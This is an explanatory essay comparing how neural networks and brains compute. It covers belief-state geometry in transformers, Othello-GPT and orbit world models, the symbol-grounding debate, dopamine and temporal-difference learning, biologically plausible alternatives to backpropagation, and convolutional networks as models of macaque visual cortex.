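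In Marr's terms, the network computes nearly the same thing as Bayes' rule, but by a different algorithm. Bayes' rule updates the belief after each token, starting from the previous result, while attention handles all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in a small transformer starts from the long-run average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token, with older tokens counting for less. For the coins, this method would give 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.19 = 0.93 after two flips of heads, compared with the exact 0.84. A third flip of heads would push the total above 1, which is impossible for a probability. In the transformer, the layer after attention turns these rough sums into something close to the exact beliefs.

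*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) describes a small transformer whose uncertainty about a hidden-state source differed from the exact value by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, on average, for sequences as long as those in its training. It stayed close on sequences two and a half times as long, so it had not just memorised cases. But more training probably doesn't always bring a network closer to the exact beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on a three-state source like the one above, and the error in their encoded beliefs fell fairly steadily over 10 million training steps. In a single run ten times as long, the error reached a minimum, rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer cannot express the exact beliefs and settles on an approximation.

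### From small sources to language

Real text presumably depends on a huge number of hidden facts, such as the topic, the writer's mood, who is speaking and what has happened so far, and the number of combinations grows very fast. Five independent parts with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 joint states, and storing a probability for every joint state takes 242 numbers. Tracking each part separately takes two numbers per part, or ten in all. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a source with five such parts, which were combined into single tokens so that nothing in the data marked the parts. The trained networks' activations varied in about ten dimensions. When the researchers made the parts depend on each other, the networks still began by treating them as separate, even though this made their predictions worse.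 These results make it more plausible that a large model could track many hidden facts in a limited number of dimensions.

The idea is harder to test on language, because nobody knows the hidden states of English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, therefore added a known hidden state. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea nudged its activations at each token in one of eight unrelated directions. The direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbour on a ring. A new transformer, trained only on this text, partly tracked the planted state. A probe identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew how Jerpelea had made the text.

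Most of that success was possible without learning the ring. The probe matched the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49, but a control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random still scored 0.41 on the same documents. The way the network arranged the eight states is stronger evidence that it learned the ring. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one was the best fit to its activations, but not to the control's.

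In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for natural examples in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model. Levinson looked for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs would. Of 13 candidates, five passed the main test, in which the position inside the shape had to predict the next token better than any single feature did. The interventions were less convincing, because most candidates steered the model no better than randomly assembled groups did. Only one candidate did well on both tests, and it seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and it is still unclear whether large language models keep beliefs in this form.

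### Good predictions by other routes

The argument from optimal prediction applies to ideal predictors, and no trained network is ideal. Suppose a listener remembers only the latest toss. After two heads, this listener puts the probability of a third at 64%, when it should be 70%. That error raises the expected loss on the next toss only from 0.610 to 0.617. A network can therefore score almost perfectly while leaving out part of the hidden state. Even a perfect score would not show how the source or the network works inside, because infinitely many hidden Markov models produce exactly the same statistics.

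The best-known evidence that a network tracks a hidden state comes from the board game Othello and predates the belief experiments. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, only on game transcripts, which listed up to 60 moves each and included neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Because the moves completely determine the board, a good predictor should keep track of it.

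Millière and Buckner recount that later researchers could read the board from the network's activations with linear probes. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the probes worked well when squares were labeled "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black or white. The researchers then changed the activations so that the probe's output for one square flipped, and the network's next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. Millière and Buckner call this a world model in a minimal sense, an internal representation that preserves the structure of some domain and that the system uses to succeed at its task. The result contradicts the claim that prediction from sequences alone can never produce a world model.

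A person updates a mental Othello board by applying the same rule everywhere, flipping any enclosed discs. Othello-GPT also has an internal board that affects its moves, but it updates that board very differently. In 2024 a group who published their analysis on the forum LessWrong found that the network uses a "bag of heuristics", many local rules for particular squares and situations. These rules sometimes conflict, and the network combines them into a board that is usually correct. There is no evidence that it plans by playing out future moves.

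Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported similar patchiness in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), where they trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the routes included streets that could not exist, some of them passing over other streets. Performance dropped when the researchers forced detours, as one would expect if the networks were relying on an inaccurate map.

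### From Kepler to Newton

The orbit experiment that Serre and Pavlick cite is a sharper test, because we know both the pattern in the data and the law behind it. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which predicts their positions very well. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies that depends on their masses and their distance apart:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

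Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples of forces to predict the rest. But after they briefly retrained it on 1% of the forces in our own solar system, its predictions of the others were badly wrong. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different nonsensical formula for each of five sets of test systems, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law each time.

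The test is partly unfair because Newton's formula requires the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit and so could hardly be inferred from the training data. But this doesn't fully explain the failure. The network also failed on our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces along each orbit, which cancels the planet's mass. It failed again in a follow-up with pairs of bodies of similar mass.

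When Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to report the whole board, the answer was often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. The networks seem to have kept enough of the board to choose a legal move. An ideal predictor would keep more, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones later. These tests measure how a network learns a new task, so they don't contradict the earlier finding that Othello-GPT uses its internal board to predict moves. But they do show that the board is less useful for other tasks than one might have hoped.

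*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced some of the failure on orbits to the way the data had been presented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues found that the trained network's map of space was too rough for it to work out distances, let alone forces. They trained new transformers on plain coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and simplified the task to one planet and a fixed sun.

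What the new networks learned depended on how many past positions they received. When they received 100, probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When they received only the last two, probes recovered the force (about 0.999) better than the dimensions of the ellipse. The 100-position, or Keplerian, networks predicted better over long stretches, but Liu and colleagues regard them as mere curve-fitters and the two-position, or Newtonian, networks as closer to physicists.

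That verdict seems a little harsh on the Keplerian network. For one planet circling one fixed sun, the ellipse together with the planet's place on it and its direction of travel contains the same information as its position and velocity. Both networks therefore track the hidden state, and the argument from optimal prediction gives no reason to prefer either form. The difference would matter in a new situation, such as a passing star that pulls the planet off course, because the star's force can be added to the sun's, but ellipses cannot be combined in this way. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian kind would generalise better to such cases. Their evidence also comes from probes alone, without interventions.

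### Whether text can reach the world

An Othello transcript fully determines the state of the board, but text is about things outside itself, and some philosophers and linguists doubt that prediction could ever connect words to those things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the grounding problem in 1990. A language model seems to be in the position of someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. That person can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on forever without learning what any of them stands for.

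The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and starts answering in one islander's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

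The octopus story makes one claim about performance and another about meaning. The claim about performance has held up poorly, since language models now give sensible advice on many kinds of emergencies, though they had more to learn from than the octopus did because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. The islanders' messages also depend on what happens to them, so predicting those messages well enough would require tracking hidden facts, such as whether a storm had just passed. This doesn't settle the claim about meaning, because one can accept that the octopus has an internal state that varies with the storms and still deny that the state is about storms.

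Beckmann and Queloz consider this doubt in a real case. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they amplified it to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature clearly affects what the model writes, but a sceptic can reply that any efficient predictor of text about San Francisco will contain something that correlates with the bridge, and that this does not amount to a thought about the bridge. Answering the sceptic requires a theory of how a state or a word comes to be about something, and philosophers have offered at least three.

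Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that words can inherit their reference. Saul Kripke pointed out that you can refer to the logician Kurt Gödel even if you know almost nothing about him or have false beliefs about him. Your use of the name links back, through other speakers, to the people who named him. If a language model belongs to the same chain of use, its "Gödel" refers to Gödel too. Kripke also required speakers to intend to use a name as they received it, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some philosophers drop this requirement, so that mechanical repetition is enough. But then even a crude program that copied out sentences would refer, and reference would tell us little about cognition. Models can also make up names for things they have just created, and those names have no earlier use from which to inherit reference.

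Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill instead locate meaning in the relations between concepts. We understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though we can't point to either, because we know how they connect with other ideas, and text is full of evidence about such connections. This fits well with the experiments on hidden structure. But it is unclear whether statistical relations between words amount to the inferences that give a concept its role. Ned Block, whose version of the theory Millière and Buckner discuss, also thought that these roles had to extend from perception to action, which a model trained only on text lacks. Another problem is that if a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, changing one belief could change the meaning of every concept.

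Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a state represents something if evolution or learning selected it for carrying information about that thing. A state can therefore be wrong, because it can fail to do what it was selected for. Training a model on people's rankings of answers favours factual accuracy, so it can select states for carrying accurate information about the world, even though the earlier training to predict the next token seems to concern only language. Mollo and Millière conclude that a model can represent the world without a camera or a body, and that having them would not be enough for it to do so.

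The theory's weak point is that people can only reward what seems accurate to them, so training may select states that track what sounds true. Training that rewards a model when its program runs correctly has less of this problem, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression. The theory also has the odd consequence that two networks with identical weights could differ in whether their states represent the bridge, because one had the right training and the other came about by accident. Both would produce every answer through the same steps, so the difference in grounding would not be a difference in how they work.

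## Learning from error in brains and machines

A neural network learns its weights through a long series of corrections. Brains also learn from prediction errors, the differences between what they expected and what happened. When animals learn about rewards, some of their brain cells behave very much as if they were running an algorithm that engineers also use. Deep networks such as language models learn through a different algorithm, backpropagation, whose textbook form the brain probably cannot run.

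### The temporal-difference error

In the 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to expect an outcome after a signal, and then presented a second signal together with the first. The rats did not learn about the second signal, although the outcome followed it every time. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* that the rats already expected the outcome, so there was no error to learn from. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into an equation in which bigger errors cause more learning. Their model did not represent time within a trial, and in the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to events that unfold moment by moment.

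Their method, temporal-difference learning, gives every situation, or state, a value V. This is the total reward the learner expects from that point on, with later rewards counting for less. When the learner moves to the next state, it computes

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward it has just received and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. It then corrects the earlier value:

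new V(now) = V(now) + α × error

where α is the learning rate.

Suppose a bell rings now and then, and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows it. We set α to 0.5 and γ to 1, and give the time before the bell and after the juice a value of 0. The first drop produces an error of 1, which raises the bell's value to 0.5. The second drop produces an error of 0.5 and the third an error of 0.25. The bell also starts to produce an error, because it suddenly raises the expected reward.

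| Trial | Value of the bell | Error at the bell | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

With practice, the error moves from the reward to the first sign of the reward, and it turns negative if the reward doesn't arrive. If a light now comes on before the bell, the light gains value from the bell in the same way. The learner corrects each guess using the next one, so it doesn't have to wait for the final result. This is very useful in long games, and programs have used the method to learn backgammon and chess to a master's standard.

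### The match with dopamine

Dopamine is a chemical that midbrain neurons release in many other parts of the brain. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that dopamine neurons in macaques fire in almost exactly the pattern in the table. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons they had recorded fired more at an unexpected reward or at a cue that predicted one, didn't react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later experiments tested whether these signals cause learning. Dudhabhate and Costa describe a 2013 version of Kamin's experiment in which researchers used light to stimulate rats' dopamine neurons, and the rats did learn about the second signal. In other experiments, silencing dopamine neurons had the effect of a negative error.

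AI researchers later suggested a refinement. A value is an average, so it is the same for a certain 5 drops of juice as for an even chance of 0 or 10. Distributional reinforcement learning captures the difference by using many learners that give different relative weights to positive and negative errors. A learner that gives positive errors three times the weight of negative ones will settle on 7.5 drops for the gamble, where the weighted errors balance, since 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 7.5 − 0. A learner with the opposite bias will settle on 2.5. For the certain 5 drops, every learner settles on 5, so the spread of their values shows how uncertain the reward is.

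*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and Uchida, 2020) tested this idea on recordings from mice. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises the evidence that dopamine neurons differ in how large a reward must be to count as better than expected, and that neurons giving more weight to positive errors need larger rewards, as the theory predicts. Researchers could also work out the range of possible rewards from the neurons' responses. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate cortex. This is unusually good evidence for a shared algorithm, because engineers developed the method for machines and it then correctly predicted details that neuroscientists had not been looking for.

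### Looking back from the reward

Some findings fit the theory less well. Dopamine neurons respond when a reward changes in kind but not in value, and dopamine contributes to learning that involves no reward. Dopamine can also rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Theorists have explained this rise by assuming that value increases ever more steeply near the goal, but learning without reward is harder to fit into a theory about errors in value.

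Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward to whatever came before it. Suppose a bell precedes every drop of juice, but only one bell in five brings any. The chance of juice after a bell is 20%, whereas the chance that a bell came before the juice is 100%. An animal could store the backward probability and get the forward one from Bayes' rule:

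P(juice | bell) = P(bell | juice) × P(juice) / P(bell)

On this theory, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, and only looks like a prediction error in the usual experiments. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests in mice for which the two theories make different predictions. In one, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signalled prediction errors, the response should have started high and fallen slightly as the mice came to expect sugar. Instead it rose in every mouse. In another test, they lengthened the delay between a tone and the sugar from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice learned to lick later, but the tone still produced as much dopamine as before, although the longer wait for sugar should have made the tone less valuable.

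Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, replied with an experiment that favours the older theory. They gave mice extra rewards between trials. When these rewards came without warning, the mice licked less and released less dopamine in response to the original cue. When another cue came before the extra rewards, the responses to the original cue did not change. The retrospective theory does not easily explain this difference, because a smaller share of rewards follows the original cue in both cases. A temporal-difference model can explain it if the time between trials counts as a state with its own value. Rewards without warning raise the value of that state, so the original cue brings a smaller increase in value. When another cue comes before the extra rewards, their value is assigned to that cue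 instead.

One could object that a theory is hard to refute if its defenders can choose the states after seeing the data. Qian and colleagues partly answer this objection. They trained recurrent networks by temporal differences, and the networks developed similar states without anyone specifying them.

The brain's wiring also provides evidence. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate neurons in the striatum, a region that receives a lot of dopamine and whose activity tracks value. If dopamine neurons compute a temporal-difference error from this activity, they should fire more when it starts and less when it stops. During steady stimulation without a reward, V(next) equals V(now), so the error should be (γ − 1)V, slightly below zero. The dopamine neurons responded as predicted in all three cases, in mice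 with no training on the task. From the size of the responses, Campbell and colleagues estimated γ at about 0.53 per second, so a reward loses nearly half its value for each second of delay. Artificial stimulation can't show how much the circuit contributes to ordinary learning, so they also silenced the region in mice that had learned to expect water after an odour. The odour then produced less dopamine activity, and the expected water produced much more.

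The retrospective theory has since had its own successes. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone predicts sugar water, with gaps of about one minute or ten minutes between trials. The mice needed an average of 94 trials to learn with the short gap and 9 with the long one, so both groups took about the same total time. This rule held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes but broke down at one hour, when the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

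A standard temporal-difference learner has a fixed learning rate per trial, so removing nine out of ten trials should greatly slow its learning. The retrospective model updates the backward probability only when a reward arrives, and it must learn more from each reward when rewards are rare so that all the terms in Bayes' rule cover the same stretch of the past. Burke and colleagues could get a temporal-difference model to roughly fit the behaviour by scaling its learning rate to the gap, but the theory itself doesn't require this scaling.

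*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which mice learned that either of two tones might be followed by sugar. The researchers then played tone A without sugar until the mice stopped responding to it. Mice that heard only tone A in this phase relearned it within a few trials once the sugar returned, so the memory had survived. Mice that also kept receiving sugar after tone B relearned tone A as slowly as if it were new. The retrospective theory predicts this, because every reward that arrives without tone A weakens the link from the reward back to that tone. When the researchers suppressed dopamine activity at those rewards, the memory of tone A survived.

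Both 2026 studies come from Vijay Mohan Namboodiri's laboratory, which proposed the retrospective theory, while Naoshige Uchida's laboratory produced the reply and the wiring study. Independent groups should repeat the decisive experiments. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the temporal-difference theory significantly or to abandon it. For now, the temporal-difference error describes much dopamine activity very well, but it is uncertain whether the brain learns by the temporal-difference algorithm or by another that produces similar signals in simple tasks.

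### How backpropagation assigns blame

Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once. In a March 2026 interview with MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett called learning from such broadcasts inefficient because all the neurons "basically get only one signal". A shared signal can indicate that an action went badly, but not how each connection between neurons should change. Working that out is called the credit assignment problem.

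Backpropagation calculates exactly how a change in each weight would affect the error. In a small example network, an input x = 1 passes through a weight w₁ = 0.5 to a hidden unit, whose output h passes through a weight w₂ = 2 to the output y. Each unit outputs the value it receives, the correct output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error.

1. The network computes h = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and y = 2 × 0.5 = 1, and keeps both numbers.
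2. The error at the output is 1 − 2 = −1.
3. The slope of the loss for w₂ is the output error times h, or −0.5.
4. The output error travels back through w₂, which gives the hidden unit an error of −1 × 2 = −2.
5. The slope for w₁ is the hidden unit's error times x, or −2.
6. With a step size of 0.1, w₂ becomes 2.05 and w₁ becomes 0.7, and the output improves from 1 to about 1.44.

In a larger network, a hidden unit j adds up the errors of all the units k that it feeds, each multiplied by the weight between them, and multiplies the total by the slope of its own function f:

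errorⱼ = f′(inputⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖ errorₖ

Repeating this layer by layer, from the output back to the input, gives every weight its own correction.

Brains seem unable to carry out backpropagation for at least three reasons. Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weight that carried the signal forward, but signals cross a typical synapse, the junction between two neurons, in only one direction. The brain would need a return connection of equal strength and would have to keep the two equal as both changed, and the anatomy of the cortex does not support this. The network also has to finish its forward pass and hold the results while the errors travel back, whereas neurons receive signals from the senses and from higher brain areas at the same time. Finally, errors can be negative, but a neuron's firing rate cannot. Dopamine neurons signal negative errors by firing less than usual,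 but their firing can only fall to zero, which limits how large an error they can signal.

### Substitutes that a brain could run

Learning does not require exact symmetry. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn when errors travel back through fixed random weights, a method called feedback alignment. Suppose the return weight in the tiny network is −1 instead of 2. The first corrections push w₁ the wrong way, and the output gets worse. But once w₁ is negative, h is negative too, and the ordinary corrections to w₂ push it down until it also falls below zero. The return weight then has the same sign as w₂, and the output climbs to 2 as the product of two negative weights. In effect, the forward weights adapt to the feedback. In later tests, some by the same researchers, the method performed much worse than backpropagation on difficult image recognition.

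In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and separate error neurons carry the difference between the predicted and actual activity. The network's activity adjusts until the errors are as small as possible, and each synapse then changes according to the activity of the neurons it connects. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz showed in 2017 that such a network can approximate the corrections made by backpropagation using only this local information. However, the network needs many error neurons and time for its activity to settle.

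In 2024 Bogacz, Yuhang Song and colleagues argued that the settling is an advantage. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activity changes as a result. In prospective configuration, as they call it, the neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and the weights then change to make that activity the normal response. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear has an injured ear and hears nothing. Backpropagation weakens the link from the sight of the river to the hidden units that predict both, so the bear also expects less salmon next time. With prospective configuration, the links from those hidden units to the smell grow stronger to compensate, and the bear still expects salmon. Animals do seem to learn more like this, but that does not show that their neurons settle in the proposed way.

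A third group of proposals relies on the shape of the pyramidal cell, the main type of neuron in the cortex. Signals from the senses arrive mostly near the cell body, while signals from higher areas arrive at the far ends of its dendrites, the branches that receive input. A cell could therefore handle sensory signals and errors at the same time in different places. In one version, the error changes the share of the cell's signals that are rapid bursts instead of single spikes. More bursts than usual strengthen the active synapses and fewer weaken them, so the cell can represent negative errors as well as positive ones. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* lists other ways to keep sensory signals and errors apart, such as using separate neurons, different timing, or a circuit that predicts the top-down input and cancels it.

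### Searching for the error signals

To test whether neurons receive individual teaching signals, researchers need to know which way each neuron should change, and nobody knows this for ordinary skills. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in February 2026) describes how Harnett's group solved this problem by inventing a skill. The researchers chose eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and connected them to a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in half of the neurons turned the stripes towards a target angle, activity in the other half turned them away, and the mouse got a sugary reward when the stripes reached the target. Six mice learned the task.

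The researchers recorded each neuron's cell body and its distant dendrites and measured whether the dendritic signal was larger or smaller than the cell body's activity would predict. When the stripes were approaching the target, the dendritic signals were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and relatively weak in the unhelpful ones. When the stripes were moving away, the pattern reversed. A broadcast signal would have affected both groups in the same way. The pattern appeared in all six mice. When the researchers activated cells that inhibit the dendrites, it disappeared and the mice failed to learn.

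This is strong evidence that individual neurons receive signals suited to their role in a task, which many neuroscientists had doubted, but much weaker evidence for backpropagation. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so the experiment did not test whether errors pass back through several layers. The signals also followed changes in the error, whereas in standard backpropagation they follow the error itself. Francioni and colleagues leave open where the signals come from and whether they change synapses or only help to control the task from moment to moment. Inhibiting the dendrites could have disrupted learning in either case.

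In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of backpropagation in the human brain. If the brain sends errors back as neural activity, that activity should resemble the errors in a network given the same pictures. It should also appear after the forward responses and move from higher visual areas to lower ones. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography recordings from four. Magnetoencephalography measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows much more precisely when activity occurs. They built encoding models from the activations of image-recognition networks and from the gradients that backpropagation computes in them.

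The gradients predicted brain activity and slightly improved on predictions from the activations alone, mainly in higher visual areas and from half a second after a picture appeared. But their timing was wrong, because the match peaked at the same moment for every layer, at about the time when the last layer's activations matched best. The match with activations peaked for early layers first and later layers afterward. The gradients' arrangement in space was also wrong, with early visual areas best matching the gradients of late layers and higher areas those of earlier layers, though this trend was fairly weak (a correlation of −0.27).

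The results count against the idea that the visual cortex runs a close copy of backpropagation, but they don't rule out every related algorithm. Gradients depend on the loss, so a brain with a different goal from the network's would produce different errors even if it used the same algorithm. The adult participants may also have had little to learn from the photographs they viewed. Raugel and colleagues add that their recordings can't resolve individual synapses or the layers of the cortex, where the proposed dendritic signals would be. Neurons could well receive individual teaching signals, as in the mice, by a route unlike backpropagation.

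### When the learning rule matters

Raugel and colleagues conclude that brains and networks can arrive at similar representations through different kinds of learning. Two systems with different learning rules may therefore still use the same procedure. They are less likely to, however, because many procedures fit the same examples and the learning rule affects which one a system learns, as it did for the two skull networks.

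When we are trying to explain learning, the mechanism is the learning rule. By the end of training, the mice with ten-minute gaps licked at the tone about as often as those with one-minute gaps. A temporal-difference model and a retrospective model can both reproduce that final behaviour, but only the retrospective model explains why the mice with longer gaps needed a tenth as many trials to reach it.

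## Recognising objects

A brain and a network that learn by different rules could still recognise a dog by the same steps. Vision is a good place to look for such a match because researchers can show the same pictures to a network and to macaque monkeys, whose visual system closely resembles ours, while recording the monkeys' neurons.

### From edges to objects

Recognising objects is hard because a single dog can produce countless images in the eye, depending on its distance, its pose and the light. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at the back of the head, in an area called V1. Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the view, and many respond best to an edge at one particular angle. The signals then pass through V2 to V4, where neurons respond to combinations of shape, colour and texture. From there they reach the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, where neurons cover large parts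 of the view and some fire strongly for whole objects such as faces. The first responses in IT come within about a tenth of a second of an image appearing.

A convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, has a roughly similar layout. Its first layer compares every patch of the picture with a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. Take a row of pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a filter with the weights −1 and 1. Sliding the filter along the row gives

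0, 0, 1, 0, 0

The filter has detected the edge between dark and light, and it would detect it anywhere in the row because it uses the same weights at every position. The network then sets negative results to zero and usually merges neighbouring outputs, for example by keeping only the largest, so that a small shift of the edge makes little difference. The second layer applies its own filters to these outputs, so a unit there can respond to two edges that form a corner. Units in later layers respond to textures and parts of objects over much of the picture, and the last layer gives each category a score. Backpropagation, not a human designer, sets the filters by adjusting them until the right category scores highest, usually on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Many newer networks are transformers that treat patches of the picture as tokens.

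### The case for convergence

In 2013 and 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained networks to label pictures, then used the networks' activations to predict the responses of IT neurons. They used neural recordings only to fit the final linear map from activations to responses. The networks predicted the responses better than models that neuroscientists had built by hand to explain the visual system. They also did better than a network trained directly to predict the responses, according to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025). In the following years, networks that labelled pictures more accurately generally predicted IT responses better too.

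Other researchers used such a network to control neurons. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence* describes how Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used the network to design texture-like pictures that should strongly activate particular sites in V4. Those sites then fired as much as 39% faster than for any natural picture. This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs, because the pictures were unlike anything the monkeys would normally see.

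The popular explanation was that hard tasks have few solutions. There are many ways to sort black cards from white ones, but far fewer to recognise a dog from any angle, in any light and against any background. If evolution and training both solved the harder problem, they may have reached similar solutions. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues extended this idea in the "Platonic representation hypothesis", named after Plato's theory of an ideal reality behind appearances. They argued that as networks become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike, even when one learns from pictures and the other from text, because both kinds of data come from the same world. Two networks' representations are alike in this sense if the same things are similar in both, for example if both place a beach closer to a harbour than to a kitchen.

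The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the brain and the network face the same task under similar limits. IT may not have evolved only to name objects, and networks have abilities that brains lack. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which standard networks memorised randomly assigned labels for about a million images of random static. A network that can memorise this much can solve tasks in ways that a monkey cannot.

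### Better classifiers, worse models of the cortex

If hard tasks have few solutions, networks with different designs should reach similar ones. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine networks with between 8 and 201 layers against fMRI recordings of 24 people looking at 62 pictures. For every pair of pictures, they measured how different the two brain responses were and whether the network's activations differed to a similar degree. Untrained networks accounted for about 12% of the variation that a perfect model could have explained. Training on ImageNet raised this to about 20%, and reweighting the features to fit the brain data raised it to 48%. After that, the nine networks differed from one another no more than the human participants did.

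Storrs and colleagues conclude that the networks' shared structure, a deep series of filters that each cover a small area, matters more than their differences. That supports a modest form of convergence. It also means that we cannot use the score to determine which of the nine designs is closest to the brain. Since most of the match came from the new weights, training seems to have produced useful features in the wrong proportions.

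The trend towards better predictions then reversed. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys and found that those that labelled pictures more accurately predicted IT less well. The 2025 review by Linsley, Feng and Serre puts the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained around half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02 (2023), which labels pictures better than people do, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3 (2019). Neither size, training data nor architecture explained which of the more accurate networks matched IT better.

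These networks seem to succeed by using different features. In the 2023 recordings, the parts of a picture that made the neurons fire were mostly faces, other objects and things that tend to accompany faces. In highly accurate networks, the units that best fitted the neurons often responded to the background instead. The monkeys saw only 14 pictures each, and the neurons came from areas that respond most to faces, so this result alone would be weak evidence. But data from an online game called ClickMe support it. Players highlight the parts of a photograph most useful for recognising the object, and the most accurate networks rely less on those parts than earlier networks did, with some using watermarks.

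### What psychologists know about seeing

Bowers and colleagues think prediction scores are the wrong test, because the scores average over many pictures and don't show which features produced the match. In one of their examples, researchers trained a network on photographs in which the position of a small patch of pixels indicated the category. When the patches were in suitable places, the network was as similar to macaque IT as normally trained networks were, even though it relied on the patch to classify the photographs.

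The scores also depend on the choice of pictures. According to Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize*, networks fitted to recordings from seven macaques failed badly at predicting responses to pictures unlike the ones used for fitting. Raugel and colleagues describe the match between a network's layers and the stages of the visual pathway as reliable, but Bowers and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which only the match between early layers and V1 held up.

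They would prefer to test networks with controlled experiments, in which researchers change one thing about a picture and see how the response changes. Psychologists have run such experiments for over a century, and the networks reproduce very few of the results.

| Experiment | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Give a cat's shape the texture of an elephant's skin | See a cat | Often answer "elephant" |
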